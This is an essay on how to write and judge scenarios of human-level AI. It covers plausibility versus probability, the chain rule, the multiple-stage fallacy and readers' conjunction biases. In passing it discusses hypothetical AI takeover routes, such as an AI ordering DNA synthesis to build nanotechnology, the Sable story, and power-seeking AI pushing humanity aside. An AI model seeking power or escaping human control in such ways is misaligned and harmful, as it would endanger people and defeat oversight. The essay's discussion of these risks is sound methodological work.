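# How to describe a world with human-level AI without sounding contrived

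## What a scenario of human-level AI is and what it is for

A scenario of human-level AI describes one way that machines could come to do nearly all the mental work people do, about as well as people, and what could happen afterward. Its author does not claim that it will happen. Researchers and planners write such scenarios to look for dangers early, prepare for them, and help other people picture such a future.

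Abstract claims about advanced AI are hard to picture, and concrete ones sound invented, which to a large extent they are. When someone claims that AI systems far more capable than people could take control of the world's affairs, listeners ask how exactly that would happen. One common reply is that an amateur who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen can be sure of losing without being able to name any of the moves that will beat him. That may be true, but it gives the listener nothing to prepare for. So the speaker describes a specific route, perhaps tiny machines or an engineered disease. The listener finds an unlikely step in it, the speaker answers that the step was only an example, and they return to the original question.

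### Scenario and forecast

*Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) traces the word to the theatre. In the Italian commedia dell'arte, a scenario contained the plot and instructions for the people backstage. Herman Kahn, who started scenario planning at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, reportedly liked the word because it emphasized creating a story more than forecasting.

Planners have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. To test this, Spaniol and Rowland searched the planning literature for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages, and counted the words in the 77 that contained definitions. "Future" appeared 85 times, "description" 28, "possible" 26, "plausible" 19 and "story" 18. They combined the most common words into a definition in which a scenario lies in the future, concerns forces outside its users' control, is possible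 and plausible, takes the form of a narrative, and belongs to a set of scenarios that differ in meaningful ways. Counting words is a crude test of agreement, and most of the texts come from one school of planning, which developed at Shell. Because the definition requires a set, a single story about human-level AI would not count as a scenario. People who write about AI call it one anyway, which does little harm as long as nobody takes that story for the only possibility.

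A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability and a date so that someone can score it later. "There is a 30 percent chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030" is a forecast. A story in which a company in California builds human-level AI in March 2029 is a scenario, and its author doesn't have to think March is more likely than April.

In practice, scenarios and forecasts overlap. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) insist that scenarios do not predict the future, yet they also cite a standard classification that divides scenarios into those about what will happen (called "predictive"), those about what can happen, and those about how to reach a chosen target. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and the researchers directed and fact-checked,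 Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using forecasts of advanced AI much as defence planners use scenarios. Those planners may disagree about how likely a crisis over Taiwan is, but they prepare for one without first settling the probability. Sarma and colleagues add that an official learns little from a 20 percent forecast about whether a given policy would change that probability. They also point out that the field has no resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration, so a precise probability for human-level AI is less well supported than one for rain.

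### What counts as human-level

"AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do" is one of several definitions of human-level AI, and the choice of definition can move the forecast date by decades. Sarma and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. In the large survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which requires businesses to actually put the machines to work, was 2116. Even with the definition fixed, the wording of the question could shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

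The 2047 figure was 13 years earlier than the one from a survey the year before. By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power were in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. By the autumn of 2026, some people said AGI had arrived, and others disputed this. A scenario of human-level AI therefore describes a future that many of its readers think is close and some think is already here, and they will compare it with what they see around them.

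Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A scenario writer can remove the part caused by definitions by saying at the start what the AI in the story can do, and whether the story depends on those abilities or on what businesses use the AI for.

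### Probable, plausible, credible, contrived

A reader may dislike a scenario for any of several reasons. Suppose an AI company in a story automates its own research in 2028, a blackout hits the American West Coast that autumn, and the federal government seizes the company within the week.

This story is improbable, as is almost any story with so many details. It may still be plausible, meaning that a reader thinks it could happen given present knowledge, since power grids do fail and governments do seize companies. Its credibility, in the sense used here, depends on who wrote it and whether the reader trusts them. A reader will call it contrived if the blackout seems to happen because the author needed the government to act before the story ends.

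Scenario planners have argued longest over plausibility and probability. Eidinow and Ramirez summarise the history of the two terms in *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*. In 1558 "plausibility" could mean a disposition to approve. Over the next two centuries, probability became a matter of inference and then of mathematics, while plausibility still meant seeming believable. The distinction blurred again after Bayes brought subjective belief into probability. Eidinow and Ramirez write that, for followers of Bayes, the remaining difference is that probability measures belief, while plausibility only proposes it.

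The choice of word reflects a dispute about method. Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s, arguing that probabilities presuppose a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and that nobody can list outcomes they haven't imagined. Other techniques require probabilities, such as cross-impact analysis, which examines how one event would change the chances of another. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, grants that the opponents of probabilities have largely won over later generations of planners, but considers the argument far from settled. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, reject the need to choose, and tentatively propose that planners combine the two approaches in more ways than the rival schools have allowed. This suits stories about AI rather well, because an author can put a probability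 on human-level AI by a certain year and present the rest of the story as merely plausible.

Whether readers hear the difference is another matter. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, had 264 people with university degrees study small diagrams of causes and then give a high and a low value for Covid deaths in England and for British house prices some months ahead. One group had to give "probable" values, another "plausible" ones and another "surprising" ones. Everyone started from a median house price of £264,244. The average gap between the high and low values, depending on how complicated the diagram was, came to:

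| Word in the instructions | Average gap between high and low house price |
|---|---|
| probable | £66,000 to £85,000 |
| plausible | £83,000 to £100,000 |
| surprising | £174,000 to £213,000 |

The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was small but statistically significant for house prices, and not significant for Covid deaths. "Surprising" produced wider ranges in both cases. The result may not carry over to professional planners, because the participants were not experts and each worked alone for about twenty minutes on one step of a procedure that normally takes a group days. Still, it suggests that an author who calls a story "only plausible" should expect some readers to take it as a forecast, and that asking for plausible futures may yield rather tame ones.

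Plausibility has no agreed meaning, even though every scenario of a new technology is required to be plausible, as Urueña (2019) points out in *Understanding “plausibility”*. Eidinow and Ramirez give a practical account, taken from earlier work by Ramírez, in which people build plausibility in conversation. One person tells a story, a second asks how some step could come about, and the first revises it until both accept it. They then take the result to a third person, who has new objections. Eidinow and Ramirez compare this to debugging software before release. On this account, a story is plausible to particular people, so a version that satisfies economists may still fail to convince chip designers.

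Human-level AI adds a further complication, which the philosopher Nordmann calls "plausibility squared". A reader must judge what would be plausible inside an imagined world that is itself only more or less plausible. For example, the way parliaments behave now is some evidence of whether one would ban AI lawyers. But the parliament in the scenario sits in a country where AI already does most office work, and the reader knows that country only from the author's description.

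Readers then rely heavily on their trust in the author, as they do in other fields. Braunreiter et al. (2023), in *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo*, found that executives in the Swiss energy industry often focused on a limited set of the many published energy scenarios available to them. Familiarity with the publishing organisation and its style of reporting helped them choose. This shortcut is understandable, because the models behind such scenarios are complex. But a weak scenario can get read because its author is well known, and an unknown author may have to win readers' attention through the story itself.

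A scenario can be perfectly coherent and still sound contrived, because every event in it serves the ending and it lacks the delays and irrelevancies of real events. In the study *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, participants learned a common scenario technique and wrote down what might follow if Turkey barred Syrian refugees from entering. Their scenarios were significantly more likely to be of high quality on coherence than on the other criteria, including plausibility. Coherence seems to be the easy part. Spaniol and Rowland, drawing on Ramírez and Selin, state the aim as a scenario that is neither too obvious nor too strange. This is difficult for human-level AI, because a scenario in which nothing strange happens implies that the AI has somehow not changed the world.

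### Why people want concrete stories, and why few researchers wrote them

Around 2014, in their *Project guide* for AI strategy researchers, Katja Grace and Luke Muehlhauser asked for a list of concrete ways an AI able to outperform people in any cognitive job might gain influence over world affairs. They expected the list to help with prevention, for example through surveillance or better security on particular routes to influence, and to clarify whether prevention was feasible. They also thought people would take the risk more seriously if they could read descriptions of conceivable scenarios "rather than abstract models and hard to imagine scenarios".

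They proposed that a researcher gather ideas from forums, experts and fiction, investigate how plausible each one is, work out some details, leave out anything too dangerous to publish, and write up the rest in an academic style. Their precedent was the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who described the confinement problem (how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles) a couple of decades before anyone caught an attacker exploiting it.

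Grace also asked for ideas in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*. The post starts from an existing story in which an AI works out how proteins fold, orders what it needs from a DNA synthesis laboratory, and eventually builds molecular nanotechnology. Grace then asks what the AI might do if it had neither the solution to protein folding nor a laboratory to order from. This kind of question is useful for any scenario because it shows how much of the plot depends on one convenient resource. She wanted more routes to help with preparation, and because she thought concrete pictures of doom were "probably more motivating" than abstract arguments.

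Neither the guide nor the post offers evidence for that last belief, and the two purposes can conflict. An author who writes to persuade is tempted to choose the vivid route that frightens readers most, which may not be the one most worth guarding against.

Researchers in other fields use such stories for purposes other than persuasion. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers from 2015 to early 2025 that used scenarios to explore new technologies. Of these, 21 dealt mainly with AI, and all but one of those 21 dated from 2022 or later. The researchers used scenarios to anticipate threats, learn what people need and value, provoke ethical reflection, let marginalised groups imagine their own technologies, or see how people might react to a product before its launch. A short story lets people without technical training discuss a system that they could not assess from a specification.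 Barnett and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier literature that scenarios are always selective and political, whatever their authors intend.

Despite these uses, AI researchers have written few concrete stories. When a reader asked why, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), offered some guesses. He suggested that because anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, people doubt its usefulness and retreat to vaguer stories. His other guesses were that the work is hard and slow, that it is unclear what anyone would do with the story afterwards, and that most researchers have some other plan that excites them more. Many of the people most interested in the future also expect a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far more capable in months or less, and they may feel that this leaves little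 to tell.

His remaining reason is about morale. Any detailed story that someone can produce in a reasonable time will look obviously wrong to a reader who has the right background or notices the right consideration. Writing one is demoralising if the author expects somebody to point out the mistake and others to treat it as refuting the author's whole view.

Several detailed stories, including *AI 2027*, have been written despite these obstacles. A scenario will almost certainly not come true, but that isn't a defect, because its author never claimed it would. If an expert finds that one step could not happen, that is a real defect, though the author can often fix it. Christiano himself saw a use for writing such stories. People can state their views separately on questions such as how well humans will understand the systems they train, or whether those systems will have preferences. A concrete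 story combines these guesses and shows how they could lead to a good or bad outcome.

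## Why such a scenario needs so many assumptions about the surrounding world

Suppose an author wants to describe an ordinary day in a labour ministry in 2035, five years after AI became able to do any office job. The scene is meant to show that officials approve decisions they have no practical way of checking. An official arrives at nine. Overnight, the ministry's AI has assessed 40,000 unemployment benefit claims and drafted an answer to a question in parliament. She reads a dozen claims, finds nothing wrong, approves the whole batch and goes to a meeting about retraining.

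Not much happens here, but a reader can already ask why she still has a job, who the 40,000 people are, and what the ministry hopes to retrain them for. The author can't answer without deciding how much of the rest of the world works.

### The office example

The writer has to decide how the AI works. If it learns from each case, as a new clerk does, then after a few years it will have learned things about the ministry's files that any replacement would lack, and the ministry will find it hard to change supplier. If it learns only when its maker retrains it, the ministry is probably using the same system as every bank. The method also affects how much computing an hour of work takes, and so what it costs.

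If the AI costs $25 an hour, a working year of 2,000 hours costs $50,000. That may be about what a clerk costs, so the ministry has little reason to dismiss anyone. At 25 cents an hour, the year costs $500, and the author has to explain why any clerks remain.

An AI that every bank, insurer and ministry wants will stay that cheap only if there are enough chips and electricity to run a great many copies. How hard supplying them would be is very uncertain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, think making the chips would be easy if the world's AI needed some 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which chips are cut), and nearly impossible if it needed a billion.

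If AI systems need enormous factories and power plants, perhaps only a few companies and governments can own them. The ministry then rents its AI, and a foreign company may hold the records of every unemployed person in the country. The scene also depends on whether the law allows this and whether it allows a machine to refuse a claim. It more or less needs a law requiring a human signature, because otherwise it is hard to explain why the official is there.

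Employment depends on both price and law. If private offices have been free to use AI at 25 cents an hour for five years, many of the claimants are presumably former office workers, and the government has to fund their benefits while it collects less tax on wages. If employment has hardly changed, the author has to explain what else protected those jobs. The retraining meeting makes sense only if former clerks can still find work as, say, electricians, which suggests that robots are still expensive or clumsy.

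The author also has to make assumptions about other countries. A country that requires human signatures will work more slowly than a neighbour that doesn't, so the author needs a reason why the law has survived. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expect the invention of human-level AI to make war more likely, since a country in Russia's position might fear for its exports and its military standing. A war would probably affect a labour ministry, so the author has to decide whether one has happened.

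Finally, the office will have used weaker AI for years before 2030. The ministry may have stopped hiring trainees by then. If so, its younger staff will never have assessed a claim by hand.

That makes nine assumptions for a scene of a few sentences, most of them about things the author didn't particularly want to discuss. A later date requires more assumptions. By 2060, AI able to do any office job would have been at work for thirty years, and the author would have to decide what it had done to science, government and the economy, and whether there was still a labour ministry. Each answer about 2040 limits the answers available for 2050. If events could go three ways in each decade, the author would be choosing among 3 possible histories after ten years and 27 after thirty.

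Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story about an AI called Sable that brings humanity to ruin. In an online supplement, *Why did you pick this setup?*, they explain that they started the story as soon as possible because a later start would have meant inventing more of the history in between, though they are unsure whether such a situation will arise soon. They compare the problem to describing the present to people in 1925, most of whom had never listened to a radio or seen a refrigerator. To explain social media to them, one would first have to change their whole picture of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Nearcasting, which asks how advanced AI would play out in a world otherwise much like today's, involves a similar trade-off.

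### Multiplying the assumptions

The chain rule of probability gives the chance that all of a story's assumptions hold. For three assumptions it is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose a story assumes that an hour of AI work costs less than a dollar, that there are enough copies for every ministry, and that the law still requires a human signature. The probability that all three are true is the probability of cheap AI, times the probability of enough copies given cheap AI, times the probability of the signature law given both. If a story rests on seven assumptions and each has a probability of 0.7 given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.7 to the seventh power, or about one in twelve, even though each assumption is more likely right than wrong. Readers who find a story more probable with added details because the details fit together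 commit the conjunction fallacy.

An assumption can become much more probable once another is accepted. If AI is cheap and everyone wants it, there will very likely be many copies, so an author who has already assumed cheap, popular AI may give "many copies" a probability of 0.95. If two of the seven assumptions have a probability of 0.7 each and the other five nearly follow from them at 0.95 each, the product is about 0.38. A story whose assumptions follow from one another is much more probable than one with the same number of unrelated guesses.

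Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the chain rule in an entry for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The question was whether, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they took to include being in use on a large scale. They gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
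| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running cost falls below $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
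| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any such method is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they say in its defense that they chose general steps that don't presuppose a particular algorithm, and that they tried to imagine a world already on its way to such AI. That world would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's, but it would also face more regulation and a greater danger of war.

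Still, the 0.4 percent doesn't apply directly to the office story. Ministry clerks don't need robot bodies, and the last five steps in the table are largely about missing the 2043 deadline, which matters less to a story about what happens five years after AI can do the work. The running-cost step lowers the product more than any other, and without it the product would be 2.5 percent. That step is also extremely uncertain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from an estimate of the human brain's computing power and thought it 80 percent likely that AI would need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much.

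### Why an improbable story can have a probable ending

The office scenario's central claim is that officials approve decisions they can't check. The scenario also needs context assumptions, which are guesses about the surrounding world, such as the price of AI. The official's arrival at nine is an illustrative detail, which helps the reader picture the scene but could change without affecting the claim. A reader who objects that AI will never cost 25 cents an hour may be right, but hasn't yet shown that the central claim depends on that price.

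The 0.08 is the probability of one set of assumptions. The central claim could also come true in worlds where some of those assumptions are false, so its probability is a sum over every path that leads to it. To get the sum, multiply the probability of each path by the probability of the outcome on that path, and add the results. With invented numbers for the office example:

| Path | Probability of the path | Probability of the outcome on that path | Product |
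|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry rents AI from one foreign company (the story as told) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| The government runs its own AI | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Anything else | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.56 |

The story as told, including its ending, has a probability of 0.09, while the outcome has a probability of 0.56. Suppose a critic proves that no ministry will ever rent AI from a foreign company. This rules out the first path, and the story with it. The other two paths share the first path's probability in proportion to their own, and the outcome's probability falls only slightly, from 0.56 to about 0.52.

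Yudkowsky and Soares defend their own story by arguing that an outcome is easy to predict when almost all paths lead to it, even if nobody can predict the path. They sketch three other ways the story could begin. In one, a breakthrough lets AI learn far more efficiently. In another, progress stalls for years before somebody finds a better algorithm. In the third, AI improves slowly and people patch each problem as it appears, until AI systems acting together could push humanity aside.

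This defence works only if the other paths are also likely to lead to the same outcome, and a single vivid story is no evidence that they are. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this, writing that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book rather than the details of the story. A reader who rejects those arguments has no reason to accept the ending just because the route to it was arbitrary.

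### The multiple-stage fallacy

A critic can also underestimate a claim's probability badly by splitting it into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy."

The main example in *multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver reasoned that Trump would have to get through six stages and had at best an even chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four of them and prediction markets gave him a 75 percent chance of the nomination, whereas even odds at each of the two remaining stages would have meant 25 percent. According to the entry, a low estimate may have been reasonable in advance, and the more likely mistake was to assume that a candidate who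 had already won four stages would still have only an even chance at the next.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's list of what goes wrong:

- People multiply the probabilities that the steps have today, when each should assume that all the earlier steps succeeded. Even people who know this rarely change their minds enough, because imagining a surprise is less instructive than seeing one.
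- They overlook other routes, so they count some steps as necessary when they aren't.
- They prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, so that adding steps can push almost any result toward zero. A sceptic with a motive will be tempted to add more of them.

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way. Kaufman disagrees. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that he did make each step conditional on the earlier ones, and that he knows of no serious alternative route to being revived. He adds that people routinely multiply steps to estimate conversion rates, such as the share of visitors who become customers, and do much better than they would by guessing the total. So the method can work, but a business can count how many people pass each stage,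 and nobody can do that for a first encounter with human-level AI.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, took more precautions than most. He split the claim that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each assuming the earlier premises were true, and multiplied these to get about 5 percent. He then warned readers about the biases on Yudkowsky's list. He also treated the result as a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

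Carlsmith also restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5 percent, but he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so the agreement proves little. He warns that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to be true. When he tried low and high values for the six premises, the answer ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. By May 2022 his own estimate had risen above 10 percent. He also doubted the picture as a whole, which seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of that type usually turn out wrong.

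Saying that each probability is conditional isn't enough to avoid the fallacy. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) at 2.6 percent. He multiplied the probabilities of five stages and said that each one assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the blogger had committed the fallacy anyway, partly by falling back on general uncertainty at each stage and partly by leaving out routes such as deliberate misuse or a gradual loss of human control.

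Harms illustrates the effect of such general uncertainty. Suppose humanity must survive advanced AI in each of the next hundred years, and someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 gives a modest-sounding 99 percent chance of surviving that year. Using the same figure for every year implies a 63 percent chance of extinction within the century. Multiplying makes disaster look likely here because the stages are steps toward survival. Bentham's Bulldog multiplied steps toward disaster, which made it look unlikely. When an argument multiplies many probabilities, it helps to check which outcome the author has divided into steps.

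### When nobody can list the paths

Summing over paths also has a problem, because the total can depend heavily on paths nobody has described. In the office table, "anything else" supplies 0.35 of the total of 0.56, assuming the outcome has a probability of 0.5 on those unnamed paths. If that probability is 0.1, the total falls to 0.28, and if it is 0.9, the total rises to 0.84. There is no good way to choose between these numbers without knowing what the paths are.

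*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) objects that a model's estimate of the probability of doom depends on how many unknown ways to survive someone supposes there are. In the model, humanity survives if at least one of four protections works: AI progress stalls for technical reasons, people ban the research, powerful AI turns out to have harmless goals, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. If each protection has a 50 percent chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the probability of doom is 6.25 percent. The original presentation of the model suggests adding a category for ways to survive that haven't been thought of yet. If that category also has a 50 percent chance, the probability of doom falls to 3.125 percent. But if the category contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50 percent chance, the probability falls to 0.39 percent. Grossi concludes that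 there is no sensible basis for a number or even a range.

The known paths can also mislead, because they may depend on one another. Grossi supposes that half of the ways to oversee powerful AI rely on AI with harmless goals. Those methods fail whenever the AI's goals are harmful, which raises the original 6.25 percent to about 9.4 percent.

Technologies have often developed in ways nobody would have foreseen. Grossi mentions that engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and that Bell Laboratories at first declined to seek a patent on the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones.

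The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that an author who adds up many routes can also overestimate their total probability. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a true probability of 0.04, the total is 0.4, but an author who guesses 0.08 for each gets 0.8. According to the post, people rarely do this sum openly. They call the case for their conclusion "disjunctive", meaning that many routes lead to it, and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

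So neither the product nor the sum is likely to give a trustworthy probability for a scenario of human-level AI. The sum still helps show what an objection has refuted. An author can leave the unnamed paths without a probability and look for a reason that holds on every named path. In the office example, the reason might be that AI produces decisions faster than people can read them, whoever owns the AI.

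### A test for each detail

For each detail, the author can ask whether changing it would change the central claim. If the official arrives at ten, nothing else changes. If the government owns the AI instead of a foreign company, she still approves 40,000 decisions after reading a dozen, so the claim holds. The scenario needs an owner, but the author can treat the foreign company as an illustrative detail.

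If AI cost $200 an hour, the ministry would probably use it for only a few difficult cases, and the official could read them all. The central claim would then fail, so the author needs to argue that AI will be cheap. Without the signature law, no official would approve anything, so the claim would be false as worded, although the worry behind it may be worse. The author might then change the claim to one about whether anyone can check the decisions. Cheap robots would make the retraining meeting pointless but wouldn't affect the approvals, so the author can cut both the meeting and the assumption about robots.

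The test takes some care because the details are linked. A price of $200 also changes the number of copies, the level of unemployment and probably the number of claims, and the author has to work out those changes before deciding whether the claim still holds. Some details matter only in combination. Having several competing suppliers would let the ministry pay for one company's AI to check another's, but only if the law allows both companies to see the claimants' records. An author who changed only the number of suppliers, and then only the privacy law, would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

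## How readers judge a detailed story about the future

By the chain rule of probability, each detail an author adds to a scenario can only lower the probability that all of it will come true. Readers' beliefs often don't follow this rule. One extra detail can make a story more convincing, while another can make the same reader dismiss the whole thing.

### How detail raises belief

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The average estimate was 0.14 percent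 for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events, more than three times as high.

A question about oil produced the same pattern, as did one about floods that 245 students at the University of British Columbia answered:

| Event alone | Average estimate | Event with a cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the superpowers suspend relations | 0.47% |
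| US oil consumption falls by 30 percent | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30 percent | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |

If a Californian earthquake causes a deadly flood, then a deadly flood has occurred, so the statement that includes the earthquake can't be more probable than the one that mentions only the flood. The averages are geometric means of answers on a nine-step scale, and their exact values probably matter less than which one is higher.

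Nobody in these experiments saw both versions, so no individual forecaster contradicted himself. In other experiments, people saw both options and did contradict themselves. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 percent chose the feminist bank teller.

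Tversky and Kahneman tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to answer correctly. They added the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the plain bank-teller statement, and 57 percent still rated the combination as more likely. When asked which statement they would bet on, 56 percent chose the combination. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36 percent still made the error. Doctors made the same error on a medical question. On average, 91 percent of them ranked a combination of an untypical symptom and a typical one as more likely than the untypical symptom alone.

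Extra words alone don't have this effect. When Tversky and Kahneman told people only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly. In another problem, 58 percent of students thought that a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29 percent when the combined statement was about one man's heart attack and another man's age, so people were apparently responding to the connection between age and heart attacks.

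A motive supplies the same kind of connection. Students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer convicted of smuggling, and ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation into him by likelihood. One group saw the statement that he had killed one of his employees, and 23 percent ranked it above his being a drug addict. Another group saw the statement that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, and 50 percent ranked it above drug addiction. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and is not something readers would have thought of immediately.

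Scenario writers add such details all the time. In the labour ministry story, an official approves 40,000 decisions in a batch, and a reader may wonder why the law still requires her signature. The author might add that in 2031 another ministry's AI wrongly stopped the benefits of thousands of disabled people, and that parliament responded by passing the law. This explains the law, sounds likely, and isn't the first thing a reader would think of. Most readers will probably find the story easier to believe, although the author has added a scandal, a date and a political reaction, any of which could be wrong.

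### Imagining an event

Readers also picture the events in a story, and picturing an event can be enough to make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than students who imagined Ford winning did. Another 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but imagining it had no effect on their predictions of the team's season record.

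In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined outcome, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. So a story may make its ending seem more likely even if it contains no argument for that ending.

Imagining an event can change what people do as well as what they expect. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) summarises experiments that Gregory and others published in 1982. People who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. Psychologists usually explain such results by availability, meaning that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it.

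Reading several different stories doesn't necessarily correct this. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports experiments in which experts considered detailed scenarios of several possible futures. The probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 percent. A reader of AI scenarios could make the same mistake by giving 50 percent to a story of disaster, 40 percent to one of prosperity and 30 percent to one in which progress stalls. Each figure looks reasonable by itself, but they add up to 120 percent.

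### Burdensome details

In *Burdensome Details* (2007), Yudkowsky applies the conjunction fallacy to predictions about future technology. For example, a forecast that President Reagan would provide federal support for unwed mothers sounds more plausible if it adds that he would also cut federal support to local governments. Yudkowsky explains that the plausible claim compensates for the implausible one, as if people averaged the two probabilities when they should have multiplied them. He worries that futurists may win belief in the same way, and thinks people should become wary whenever they see "and" in a prediction.

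In a draft book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) cites an experiment on business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. Researchers asked how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, students offered $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for cover on both flights, and $7.44 for cover on the entire trip. They offered less than half as much to insure the entire trip as to insure the flight home alone, even though the trip included that flight.

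Governments can make the same mistake with larger sums. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint that the United States was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism while taking money from emergency services that could respond to any disaster. A frightening story about AI could likewise lead people to guard against the path to disaster it describes and neglect the others.

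Detail can make people feel too safe as well. Yudkowsky imagines someone saying that there is no need to worry about a war fought with nanotechnology, because a United Nations commission will develop it first, stop it from spreading, and keep control until a defensive shield is ready. The danger remains if any step fails. He adds that people tend to overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen.

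### Objections to the experiments

Some critics think people gave sensible answers to badly worded questions. In *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, a message to a mailing list, Loosemore (2006) argues that people offered "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist" as alternatives may naturally take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that people infer the meaning of "probable" from its context, and that they make far fewer errors when a question asks for counts. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on a talk by Yudkowsky, objects that "plausible does not mean probable".

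Tversky and Kahneman ran one experiment that avoids most of these difficulties, because the question contained neither "probable" nor an "and" between two claims about the same thing. Students chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with a green in front, so it could appear only if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent chose the longer sequence, presumably because it contained more green.

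Gigerenzer's point about counts has better support, some of it from Tversky and Kahneman themselves. They asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for the combination. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25 percent did so, and this fell to 11 percent when they first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. An author could ask readers to imagine 100 ways the 2030s might go and say how many include both the benefits scandal and the signature law. This might not work as well, because the 100 futures aren't a real group like the men in the survey.

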